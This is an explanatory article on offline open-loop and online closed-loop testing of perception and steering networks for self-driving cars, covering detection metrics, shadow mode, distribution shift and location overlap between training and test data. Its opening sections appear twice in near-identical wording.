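# Offline and online testing of deep-learning perception in self-driving cars

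## What do offline open-loop and online closed-loop testing mean for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car's perception system finds objects, lanes and free space in data from cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. It does this with deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. Developers test a perception network in two ways. They run it on recordings that people have labelled and count its mistakes, and they put it in a real or simulated car and observe how the car drives. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) calls the first offline testing and the second online testing. Offline testing comes straight after training and is fairly cheap. Online testing follows, and takes more time and money because the network needs a car to run in, even if simulated. It can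 also be dangerous on a public road.

### From camera frame to steering wheel

What a test measures depends on where the network sits in the car. Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h when its front camera photographs a cyclist pulling out from behind a parked van.

In a modular driving stack (the chain of software from sensors to steering and brakes), separate programs process that frame one after another. A detection network turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist", a position, a size and a heading. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual format as a three-dimensional box around each moving object. A second perception network may assign every pixel to a category such as road, pavement or vehicle, a task called semantic segmentation. Tracking software matches the new boxes to those from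 earlier frames and estimates that the cyclist is moving left at, say, 3 metres a second. Localization software estimates the car's own position. The planner uses all of this to choose a path and a speed, perhaps slowing to 30 km/h while staying in the lane, and the controller converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The camera then takes its next picture. At twenty frames a second, the car has moved about 70 centimetres since the last one, or a little less if it has begun to brake, so the new picture depends slightly on how the software responded to the previous one.

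Real stacks have more parts than this. Stanley, the robot car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, had around thirty modules in six layers. Clear hand-overs between modules let an engineer trace a bad manoeuvre back to, for instance, a missed object. But they also discard information. Tampuu and colleagues point out that later modules cannot recover anything the boxes leave out, and the detector's uncertainty is often lost at the same step.

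An end-to-end model replaces all or much of the chain with one network. It takes the same frame and outputs a steering angle, or a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. Ul Haq and colleagues studied a simple kind that takes an image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle. Developers usually train such a model to imitate what human drivers did in recordings. A pure image-to-steering network produces no list of objects, so a tester has no cyclist box to check. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, that the boundary between the chain and end-to-end models is blurred in practice because some models replace only part of the chain.

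The system's design also determines the ground truth, meaning the labels that testers take as correct. For a detector, these are usually boxes that annotators drew around objects. For a steering network, the label is the angle at which the human driver held the wheel when the camera took the picture. If the recording comes from a simulator, the simulator can instead compute the angle from the course of the road. Offline results can therefore measure different things, such as the number of cyclists a detector missed or a steering network's average error in degrees.

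### The property that separates the two tests

Offline and online testing differ in one thing: whether the network's output changes its next input.

In an offline test the inputs exist before the test begins. Usually they come from held-out data, labelled recordings that the developers kept out of training. Suppose the detector misses the cyclist in frame 100. Frame 101 is exactly the picture it would have been anyway, because a human was driving when the camera recorded it, and the human braked. Engineers call this arrangement open-loop. Scoring it is simple. For a steering network, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, use the mean absolute error over a drive *d* of *n* images:

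MAE(*d*) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th image, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the steering angle the network predicts for it, and *y*ᵢ is the ground truth. The network fails the test if the average error reaches a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold based on their knowledge of the task, and may set different ones for straight roads, bends or bad weather. Object detectors need other scores, mainly ones that account for both missed objects and false detections.

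In an online test, the output affects how the car moves. It goes to the steering and brakes, either directly or through a planner, and the car's new position determines the next image. If the detector misses a cyclist in frame 100, the planner gets no signal to slow down for it, so the cyclist is closer in frame 101 than if the car had braked. This feedback makes the test closed-loop. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, which presents an end-to-end model for the open-source simulator CARLA, describes one cycle of this loop.

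## What do offline open-loop and online closed-loop testing mean for a self-driving car?

Perception is the part of a self-driving car's system that identifies objects, lanes and free space in data from cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. It uses deep neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Developers test a perception network in two ways, which Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, call offline and online testing. In offline testing, developers run the network on recordings that people have already labelled and count its mistakes. In online testing, they put it into a moving car, real or simulated, and observe how the car drives. Offline testing comes straight after training and is fairly cheap. The online tests that follow take more time and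 money because the network needs a real or simulated car. Online testing can also be dangerous on a public road.

### From camera frame to steering wheel

What a test measures depends on the network's place in the driving system. Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h when its front camera photographs a cyclist pulling out from behind a parked van.

In a modular driving stack, the software between the sensors and the steering and brakes is divided into separate programs, which handle that frame one after another. A detection network turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist", a position, a size and a heading. The usual format is a three-dimensional box around each moving object, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). A second perception network may assign every pixel to a category such as road,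 pavement or vehicle, which is called semantic segmentation. Tracking software matches the new boxes to those from earlier frames and estimates that the cyclist is moving left at, say, 3 metres a second. Localization software estimates the car's own position. The planner uses all of this to choose a path and a speed, perhaps slowing to 30 km/h while keeping to the lane, and the controller converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

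At twenty frames a second, the car moves about 70 centimetres before the camera takes its next picture, or a little less if it has begun to brake. The new picture therefore depends slightly on what the software did with the previous one.

Real stacks have more parts than this. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, had around thirty modules in six layers. Clear hand-overs between modules let an engineer trace a bad manoeuvre back to its source, such as a missed object. But hand-overs also discard information. As Tampuu and colleagues point out, later modules cannot recover anything the boxes leave out, and the detector's uncertainty is often lost at the same step.

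An end-to-end model replaces all or much of the chain with one network, which takes the same frame and outputs a steering angle or a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. The networks that Ul Haq and colleagues studied are a simple kind that turns an image from a front-facing camera into a steering angle. Developers usually train such a model by imitation, to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. A pure image-to-steering network produces no list of objects, so a tester has no cyclist box to check. The boundary between the two designs is blurred in practice because some models replace only part of the chain, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies.

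The design also determines what counts as a right answer. The ground truth is the set of labels that testers treat as correct. For a detector, these are usually boxes that annotators drew around the objects. For a steering network, the label is the human driver's steering-wheel angle when the camera took the picture. When a simulator generates the recording, it can compute the angle from the course of the road instead. Offline results can therefore be different quantities, such as an average steering error in degrees or a count of missed cyclists.

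### The property that separates the two tests

Offline and online testing differ in one thing: whether the network's output changes its next input.

In an offline test the inputs exist before the test begins. Usually they come from held-out data, labelled recordings that the developers kept out of training. Suppose the detector misses the cyclist in frame 100. Frame 101 is exactly the picture it would have been anyway, because a human was driving when the camera recorded it, and the human braked. Engineers call this arrangement open-loop. Scoring it is simple. For a steering network, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, use the mean absolute error over a drive *d* of *n* images:

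MAE(*d*) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th image, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's steering angle for it, and *y*ᵢ is the ground truth. The network fails if the average error reaches a threshold. Engineers choose this threshold from their knowledge of the task and may set different ones for straight roads, bends or bad weather. Object detectors need other scores, mainly ones that combine missed objects with false detections.

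In an online test, the network's output goes to the steering and brakes, directly or through a planner, so it affects where the car is when the next image is taken. If the detector misses a cyclist in frame 100, and the tracker has nothing from earlier frames to fall back on, the planner won't slow down for the cyclist, who will then be closer in frame 101 than if the car had braked. This is called closed-loop testing because the network's output affects its later input.

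*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes one cycle of the closed loop for an end-to-end model in the open-source simulator CARLA. Twenty times a second, the software encodes the latest sensor frame and adds it to a five-frame buffer. The network computes an action from the buffer, and the software limits that action to the permitted range and applies it before the simulator advances. No other controller intervenes, so every observation after the first follows from the network's earlier actions.

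Online testing also needs a different way of scoring. Stocco and colleagues explain that the images a network receives while driving are unlabelled, so testers cannot compute its error on each one. They instead monitor the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed and whether it hits anything. A failure is a breach of a limit set by the width of the road, the traffic rules or a safety requirement. This reasoning fits steering networks better than detectors. A simulator stores the position of every simulated cyclist, so testers can still check a detector frame by frame while the simulated car drives. The correct steering angle is harder to obtain, because a second driving program would have to propose one for each place the car reaches.

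Researchers also call offline testing model-level testing and online testing system-level testing. Stocco and colleagues compare model-level testing to unit testing in ordinary software, where a programmer checks one component by itself. They describe it as stateless, because no prediction affects the next, and system-level testing as stateful. In a modular stack, system-level testing evaluates everything between the camera and the brakes together, so an engineer has to trace a collision back through the modules before blaming the detector.

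The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, define closed-loop testing as using a virtual environment that takes the actions of the system under test into account, with simulated objects that respond to them. Open-loop testing uses a virtual environment that does not take those actions into account, for example when the system faces a recorded traffic situation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change either definition. Researchers use the terms more broadly and also count a real car on a real road as a closed loop.

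Both terms describe the test, not the car's controller. The engineer who blogs as leimao draws this distinction in *Open-Loop VS Closed-Loop*. Practically every self-driving car has a closed-loop controller, which keeps correcting itself from feedback, but its developers can still run an open-loop test on it.

### When "online" and "closed-loop" come apart

Ul Haq and colleagues use "online" and "closed-loop" to mean the same thing. Other engineers use "online" for any software that runs live on a vehicle, and in that sense a test can be online without being closed-loop, or the reverse.

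Shadow mode is the main example of online testing that is open-loop. The software under test processes live sensor data on a moving car, but a person or another system drives, and the car ignores the software's output. Missing a cyclist therefore has no effect on the next frame, just as in a recording. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) classes shadow mode as an "online" method and credits Tesla as the first company to propose it explicitly for mass-produced cars. In that account, its purpose is to pick out driving data worth collecting, and the perception checks look for objects that do not match between cameras or detections that flicker or vanish from one frame to the next. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* describes the same arrangement without using the name. An automated driving function runs in parallel with human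 drivers in customers' cars, with access to the sensors but no control.

One car can run both kinds of test at once. In the road trials of *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a small network drove a real car, with a safety layer limiting its speed to 15 km/h. Two other components, used during training to assess how risky a scene was, ran in shadow mode. The driving network was in a closed loop and the risk-assessment components were in an open one, all on the same live sensor data.

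*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related test of networks that turn images and text into driving actions. The researchers put a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled board in front of a real car, which a rule-based program drove with the networks disengaged. They then gave every version of each network the same observations from those runs. If each version had driven the car itself, it would have produced its own set of images.

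The simulator is the opposite case. The CARLA model above never touches a road, and its loop is fully closed.

Some simulations close the loop only partly. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) summarises the three modes of nuPlan, a planner benchmark built on recorded real-world driving. In open-loop mode, the ego vehicle (the car under test) follows its recorded path whatever the planner proposes. In closed-loop non-reactive mode, the planner moves the ego vehicle, but the other cars keep to their recorded paths, even if that means driving through it. In closed-loop reactive mode, a traffic model makes the other cars respond. The non-reactive mode is closed-loop in that the planner's actions affect its later inputs, but it doesn't meet the EU's wording, which requires objects that respond.

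nuPlan's papers call the recorded movement of cars "log replay", and the phrase has a second, more common meaning in perception work: feeding recorded sensor data back through the software. That second sense is the one in the list below.

### The usual sequence of tests

Developers generally move from cheap and harmless tests to expensive and risky ones.

1. On held-out data, a single network processes labelled recordings, and testers compare its outputs with the labels.
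2. In log replay, a larger part of the driving stack processes the sensor data from a past drive in its original order.
3. With software in a simulator, the driving software controls a virtual car in a virtual street.
4. With hardware in the loop, the car's actual computer runs the final software while a simulator supplies its sensor signals and receives its commands.
5. On a test track, a real car drives on a closed site among dummies and staged traffic.
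6. On a public road with a safety driver, the software drives in real traffic while a person at the controls watches and stands ready to take over.
7. In driverless operation, the car drives with nobody at the controls.

| Stage | Source of the inputs | Is the loop closed? | Is ground truth available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Labelled recordings | No | Yes |
| Log replay | Recorded sensor data from past drives | No | Only if someone labels the log |
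| Software in a simulator | Simulator | Yes | Yes for objects, from the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop | Simulated signals into real hardware | Yes | Yes for objects, from the simulator |
| Test track | Live sensors, staged scenes | Yes | Partly: testers know where they put the props |
| Public road with a safety driver | Live sensors, real traffic | Yes, until the driver takes over | Not live, only by labelling recordings later |
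| Driverless operation | Live sensors, real traffic | Yes | Not live, only by labelling recordings later |
| Shadow mode, alongside other stages | Live sensors, real traffic | No | Not live for objects; the driver's actions serve as a reference |

Shadow mode does not always come at the same point in the testing sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a general text on systems that learn by trial and error, puts it after simulation and before a limited release.

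In the mode that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls passive, the new software logs what it would have done while the existing controller still acts.

Ground truth, the last column of the table, is seldom either fully available or entirely absent. In shadow mode, the human driver's decisions can stand in for labels, as *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes. They show that the driver braked, but not why. When recorded drives have no labels, testers can derive approximate ones from another sensor. For example, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) scores released driving models on real-vehicle recordings against labels derived from lidar and then reviewed.

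"In the loop" names whatever real component takes part in a simulation. Besides software and hardware in the loop, the EU rules define three other forms:

- Model in the loop is an early stage in which developers try out an algorithm on general-purpose computers.
- Vehicle in the loop puts a real car, on a test bed or a track, into a partly virtual environment.
- Driver in the loop puts a person in a driving simulator, to test how people and the automation work together.

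According to *Closed-Loop Testing*, from the Austrian Institute of Technology, a model-in-the-loop test need not run in real time, but the equipment around a hardware-in-the-loop test has to react in real time.

Researchers use the labels loosely. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for a complete physical car on the road, although the EU rules would not. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not specify which components are simulated. They instead record whether each of six is real or virtual: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its software. The reality gap, which is how far a simulated component differs from its physical counterpart, is a separate matter.

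The two public-road stages differ in whether the car has a safety driver. The British Standards Institution's *Safety driver* (2023) defines this as someone at the controls who observes the surroundings, notices when the car departs from expected behaviour, and can take over the driving when safety requires it. The safety driver also keeps the car within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that the developers designed the system to handle. California regulates the stages separately. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), dates the state's rules for testing with a safety driver to 2014 and those for driverless testing and deployment to 2018.

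In practice, developers repeat the sequence many times. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, engineers add new and rare situations from public roads to the scenes they stage on closed courses, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022). They use simulation for situations that are hard to stage safely or would take too long to encounter by chance.

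## Why are perception models tested on held-out data first, and what can that show?

Developers repeat the whole sequence of tests for each new version of a network, so it matters how long the first step takes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared how long offline and simulator testing took for 16 lidar-based object detectors. They ran each detector in the same driving stack in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each, which took three days per detector on one graphics card. Computing a detector's offline scores took about four minutes. That excludes the time needed to record and label the data, but the same data can be reused for every later version.

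According to Stocco and colleagues, a quick first test can also expose training mistakes, such as a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network) or too few examples of some kind of scene. Testing on recordings lets developers find these mistakes without spending days on simulation or putting anyone on a road at risk.

Recordings also make a test repeatable. Two versions of a detector receive the same frames, so any difference in their scores comes from the networks. In a closed loop, the inputs diverge as soon as the two versions make the car drive differently. Stocco and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier comparison of steering networks with a simulator's autopilot. The network and the autopilot took different paths through the same scenario, so their cameras recorded different images.

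The least obvious reason for starting with held-out data is that it combines real sensor input with ground truth. Simulator images are synthetic, and images from public roads arrive without labels. To estimate a steering network's error on single unlabelled images, Stocco and colleagues took each image from just before a failure, found the most similar labelled training image, and used the training image's steering angle as the right answer, so the estimate is only approximate.

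When a detector runs on a real road, someone has to draw the correct boxes afterwards, which is slow. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) had people search 423,798 driving images for rare objects, and they spent more than a minute on each. The car that recorded *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used public dataset, had six cameras, each taking 12 pictures a second. At a minute per picture, labelling one second of driving would take more than an hour. *nuScenes* therefore labelled only two moments per second, in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore.

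### From boxes to a score

To score a detector, a program compares the boxes it reports with the labelled ones. Suppose the test data contain 100 pedestrians, and the detector reports 80 pedestrian boxes, of which 60 match a real pedestrian. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, here 60/80 or 0.75. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, here 60/100 or 0.60. Low precision means the car reacts to objects that don't exist, and low recall means it misses real ones.

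Both numbers depend on what counts as a match. The traditional rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. KITTI, an older driving dataset from Karlsruhe, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles. The same position error lowers the IoU more for small objects. Seen from above, a car might be 4.5 metres long. If the detector places its box 0.6 metres too far forward, the IoU is 3.9/5.1, or 0.76, and the box passes. A pedestrian's box might be 0.6 metres across, so the same error leaves no overlap.

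Caesar and colleagues found that pedestrians and bicycles scored zero under the overlap rule, which made it impossible to rank the detectors. For nuScenes, they instead count a match when the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes are within a set distance on the ground, and they repeat the calculation for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

A detector also gives each box a confidence score. Keeping only the most confident boxes usually gives high precision and low recall, while accepting less confident ones usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. For example, suppose a scene has four pedestrians and the detector reports four boxes, which are right, right, wrong and right from most to least confident. Precision at each correct box is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed pedestrian contributes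 zero. In a simple version of the calculation, the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes. nuScenes also averages over the four matching distances, so with ten classes its mAP is the mean of 40 values. The official calculation discards the part of the precision-recall curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because the values there are noisy. Two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same data and matching rule.

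mAP does not measure how well a detector judges an object's heading or speed, which a planner needs in order to predict where the object is going. Caesar and colleagues therefore defined the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which adds five average errors:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

Take a detector with an mAP of 0.60 and the errors below.

| Error | How it is measured | Example | 1 − min(1, error) |
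|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Metres between the centres | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Size | 1 − IoU, after aligning position and heading | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Heading | Radians | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Velocity | Metres per second | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Attributes, such as sitting or standing | Share wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to 3.55. Five times the mAP is 3.00, so the NDS is 6.55/10, or 0.655.

Under this formula, a detector can make up for missed objects by being more accurate on the ones it finds. A second detector with an mAP of 0.50, but with each error 0.10 lower, would also score 0.655. The five errors are calculated only from boxes that match a real object to within 2 metres, so a pedestrian the detector missed affects the score only through mAP. Because each error is capped at 1, a velocity error of 1 metre per second lowers the score as much as an error of 5 metres per second.

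### What a held-out test shows well

Held-out data are well suited to comparing versions of a model that differ in one respect. Caesar and colleagues tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, with the latest 1, 5 and 10 lidar scans as input. Its mAP rose from 21.9% to 27.7% and then 28.8%, while its average velocity error fell from 1.21 to 0.34 and then 0.30 metres per second. Adding a few past scans helped a great deal, especially in estimating velocity, but adding more helped little.

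Testers can also split the data by class of object and by driving condition. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera-based detectors only on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them without further training on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from the ACDC dataset. This creates a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it later receives. The table gives the AP of the most accurate of the five, YOLO11m, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

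| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Labelled objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,000 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 57 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Person | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 829 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | |

All five detectors lost at least half of their clear-weather mAP at night. For YOLO11m, the loss was far worse for buses and trucks than for cars. Its precision for people hardly changed, at 0.75 in clear weather and 0.74 at night, but its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Its detections of people were about as reliable at night as in clear weather, but it missed nearly two people in three.

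The truck result is based on only 22 labelled trucks, of which the detector found five, so the exact figure is unreliable. The clear and bad-weather images also come from different datasets, so differences in cameras or places may explain some of the drop. This effect is probably not large, since the mean score in fog was as high as in clear weather.

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. A well-calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. For YOLO11m, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly smaller at night than in clear weather. For DETR, which has a different design, the gap grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The gap is measured only on the boxes that a detector reports, so it stayed low for YOLO11m at night even though the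 detector missed most of the people.

Test results can be split by condition only if the recordings contain that condition. The real-world recordings that Ul Haq and colleagues used for steering networks contain only sunny weather. In nuScenes, 19.4% of the labelled moments are in rain and 11.6% at night.

Testers can fill such gaps by adding artificial fog, noise or blur to clean recordings, or by deleting part of the sensor data. The original labels remain usable because the objects have not moved. The scene also stays the same, unlike in a test in real bad weather, so any drop in accuracy comes from the added damage. But artificial fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect a network's output.

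The nuScenes-C benchmark applies 20 types of corruption, grouped into weather, sensor noise, motion blur and changes to the objects. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector of the same name, which combines cameras with lidar, scored 7.2 points of mAP higher than BEVFusion, an older detector of the same kind. Compared with the stronger RoboFusion, it scored 1.7 points higher in rain but 1.9 points lower in snow.

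Rare objects need their own test sets because ordinary datasets leave most of them unlabelled. For *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) chose 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. Each scene had at least one unusual object, such as an open manhole cover, a cement block or tangled wires, that the original annotators had not labelled. The researchers labelled 6,597 such objects and measured detectors' recall separately for familiar and unfamiliar classes.

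BEVFusion, trained on nuScenes, had a recall of 59.9% on familiar classes in nuScenes scenes and 0.00% on unfamiliar ones. The zero is largely due to the benchmark's design, which requires both the right place and a closely matching name. A detector with ten fixed classes cannot label a manhole cover correctly if that isn't one of them. If it put a box around a cement block and labeled it a barrier, it would get no credit, although a planner could still steer around the box. When Xia and colleagues combined BEVFusion with a model that can name objects outside a fixed list, recall on the unfamiliar classes rose to 12.1%.

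The same benchmark shows that a score on one dataset can be misleading. Of two camera-based detectors, SparseBEV had slightly higher recall than BEVFormer v2 on familiar classes in nuScenes scenes, at 61.4% and 56.6%. In scenes from the other four datasets, SparseBEV's recall fell to 7.1% and BEVFormer v2's to 27.2%.

In the talk *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Heinzemann, an engineer at the car-parts maker Bosch, concludes that testers need several held-out sets, each with its own purpose.

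### Limits that exist before any driving

Some weaknesses of held-out tests come from the data and from the way testers average the results, rather than from the missing feedback between car and camera.

Neighbouring frames are not independent. The part of nuScenes that developers commonly use for testing has 6,019 labelled moments and roughly 122,000 objects, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). These all come from 150 scenes, each 20 seconds long. A parked car that stays in view for a whole scene appears about 40 times, and a detector that fails on it once will probably fail again half a second later.

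Test results are less certain than they look when the same pedestrians appear in many frames. Suppose a detector finds 90% of 1,000 pedestrian labels. If the labels were 1,000 independent cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. If they were 25 people seen 40 times each, and the detector either always or never found each person, the margin would be about 12 points. To allow for this, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, draw 2,000 random samples of whole drives, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score varies between samples.

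Test routes can also overlap with training routes. The effect of this overlap is best documented for online mapping networks, which draw lane lines, road edges and crossings from current sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 79% of the nuScenes validation samples and 85% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. One mapping network, MapTRv2, scored an mAP of 72.7 on the original split, but 26.2 when it was retrained and tested in separate areas. Another network drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image, which suggests that it had memorised the place.

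The retrained network in that comparison was tested on different scenes, which might have been harder. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) avoids retraining by splitting one network's validation samples by location. The network, which uses aerial images as well as the car's sensors, had an mAP of 87.2 on the 5,295 samples inside the training area and 54.0 on the 283 outside it. The second figure is imprecise because those 283 samples amount to only about seven scenes' worth of driving, but the gap is large.

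Object detection is less affected when training and test data share locations, because cars and pedestrians move. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* considers the usual split by time fair for detectors, since the same vehicle will not be in the same position in both parts. Results from Poh and colleagues suggest that some effect may remain. They tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that also outputs maps and detected objects, on the original split and on one with separate training and test areas. Its mapping score fell by 59% and its detection mAP by about a fifth, from 0.418 to 0.328. The two splits had different test scenes, so it is unclear how much of the detection drop came from memorised places.

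Poh and colleagues' main experiment controls for the test scenes, but it concerns end-to-end models that plan a path. In NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for such models, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model on the original split and on a geographically separate one, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the separate split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

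Löwens and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, one model's performance did not drop on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original recordings with two other models, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They leave open whether the effect also appears in re-rendered scenes.

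Overlap between training and test locations can even reward a network for repeating a mistake in the labels. In one scene that Poh and colleagues show, the map labels omit a stretch of road that is visible to the cameras. Models trained at that location also omitted the road, which was scored as correct, while models not trained there drew it and were marked wrong.

Ordinary labelling mistakes are also common enough to matter. Embacher and colleagues required an accuracy above 98% in each batch and checked a random tenth of the data themselves. If the 98% applies to individual boxes, the rule would still allow about 10,000 wrong boxes among their 513,265. Xia and colleagues named the objects in OpenAD with an AI model that was right about 90% of the time, and people checked each stage of the work. Embacher and colleagues still found "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone"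 as separate categories in OpenAD's preview release.

Labelling rules can distort a score even when nobody makes a mistake. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. If a camera-based detector correctly finds a distant pedestrian that lidar and radar missed, the detection counts as false.

Rare objects are scarce even in very large datasets. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, and the official score covers only ten of the 23 labelled classes. In SearchAD, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. If a detector found such an object in all of 50 independent images, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Testers can get more examples by selecting scenes that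 contain rare objects, but the test set then no longer reflects how often a car would encounter them.

Finally, an average does not show which objects a detector missed. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars with MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, and found almost identical mAPs of 30.5% and 30.4%. PointPillars had a much higher AP for cars (68.4% against 47.8%) and pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%), but its AP for bicycles was 1.1%, against 24.5% for MonoDIS. A developer who looked only at the mAP would not know that PointPillars was almost useless for finding bicycles. NDS does not show this either. PointPillars scored higher on it, at 45.3% against 38.4%, mainly because it judged position and speed better.

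Averages within a class have the same weakness. As Schreier and colleagues note, mAP gives every object equal importance, so missing a parked van 60 metres away lowers the score as much as missing one that blocks the lane ahead. Researchers have proposed scores that give nearby objects more weight, but these may not predict how well a car drives any better than mAP does.

mAP also doesn't measure when misses occur, because it scores each frame separately. A detector that loses a cyclist in every tenth frame and one that loses the cyclist for two seconds of a 20-second scene both miss the cyclist in 10% of the frames. A tracker can often bridge the short gaps but may drop the cyclist during the long one. Caesar and colleagues therefore added a measure of the longest gap in each object's track. MonoDIS had the shortest gaps of the three detectors they compared, although PointPillars had a higher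 NDS than MonoDIS, and Megvii, another lidar detector, beat both on mAP and NDS.

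## Why can errors that look small on a dataset cause a crash?

The average score on a held-out test leaves out things that affect a moving car, such as the direction of the errors, how long they last and how old a result is when the planner uses it. The rest of the driving software can also make a small error dangerous or a large one harmless.

### Drift

Steering networks are the simplest example. If a car travels at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds with its heading 2.5 degrees off the direction of its lane, it covers 22.5 metres and moves 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or about one metre, sideways. Ul Haq and colleagues used this calculation in their offline tests, where a steering network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. They considered a departure of up to about a metre from the lane centre safe, and took 2.7 seconds as a cautious estimate of how long a driver needs to react and brake.

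The calculation simplifies by treating a steering error as a heading error. If the front wheels of a typical car stay turned 2.5 degrees too far, the heading keeps changing, and after 2.7 seconds the car is about 4 metres off course. If instead the steering wheel is 2.5 degrees off, and the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 at the steering wheel, the car is only about 30 centimetres off course after the same time. Ul Haq and colleagues could not find out which unit their dataset used for the recorded angles, so they followed an earlier paper's interpretation.

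Mean absolute error also ignores the direction of each error. A network that steers one degree too far left in every frame gets the same score as one that alternates between one degree left and one degree right. The first car heads out of its lane, while the second wobbles but roughly holds its position. In one simulated scenario that Ul Haq and colleagues describe, the network's error was below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

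A network could correct the drift if it had learned how. But the people who drive the recording cars usually stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few pictures taken from a metre to one side with the car pointing at the kerb. As Tampuu and colleagues explain, a network trained on these recordings has had no examples of how to recover. Held-out data from the same drives lack those pictures too, so the offline score does not measure how well the network recovers from its own errors. The network may then make a larger error, which takes the car further from the situations in the training data.

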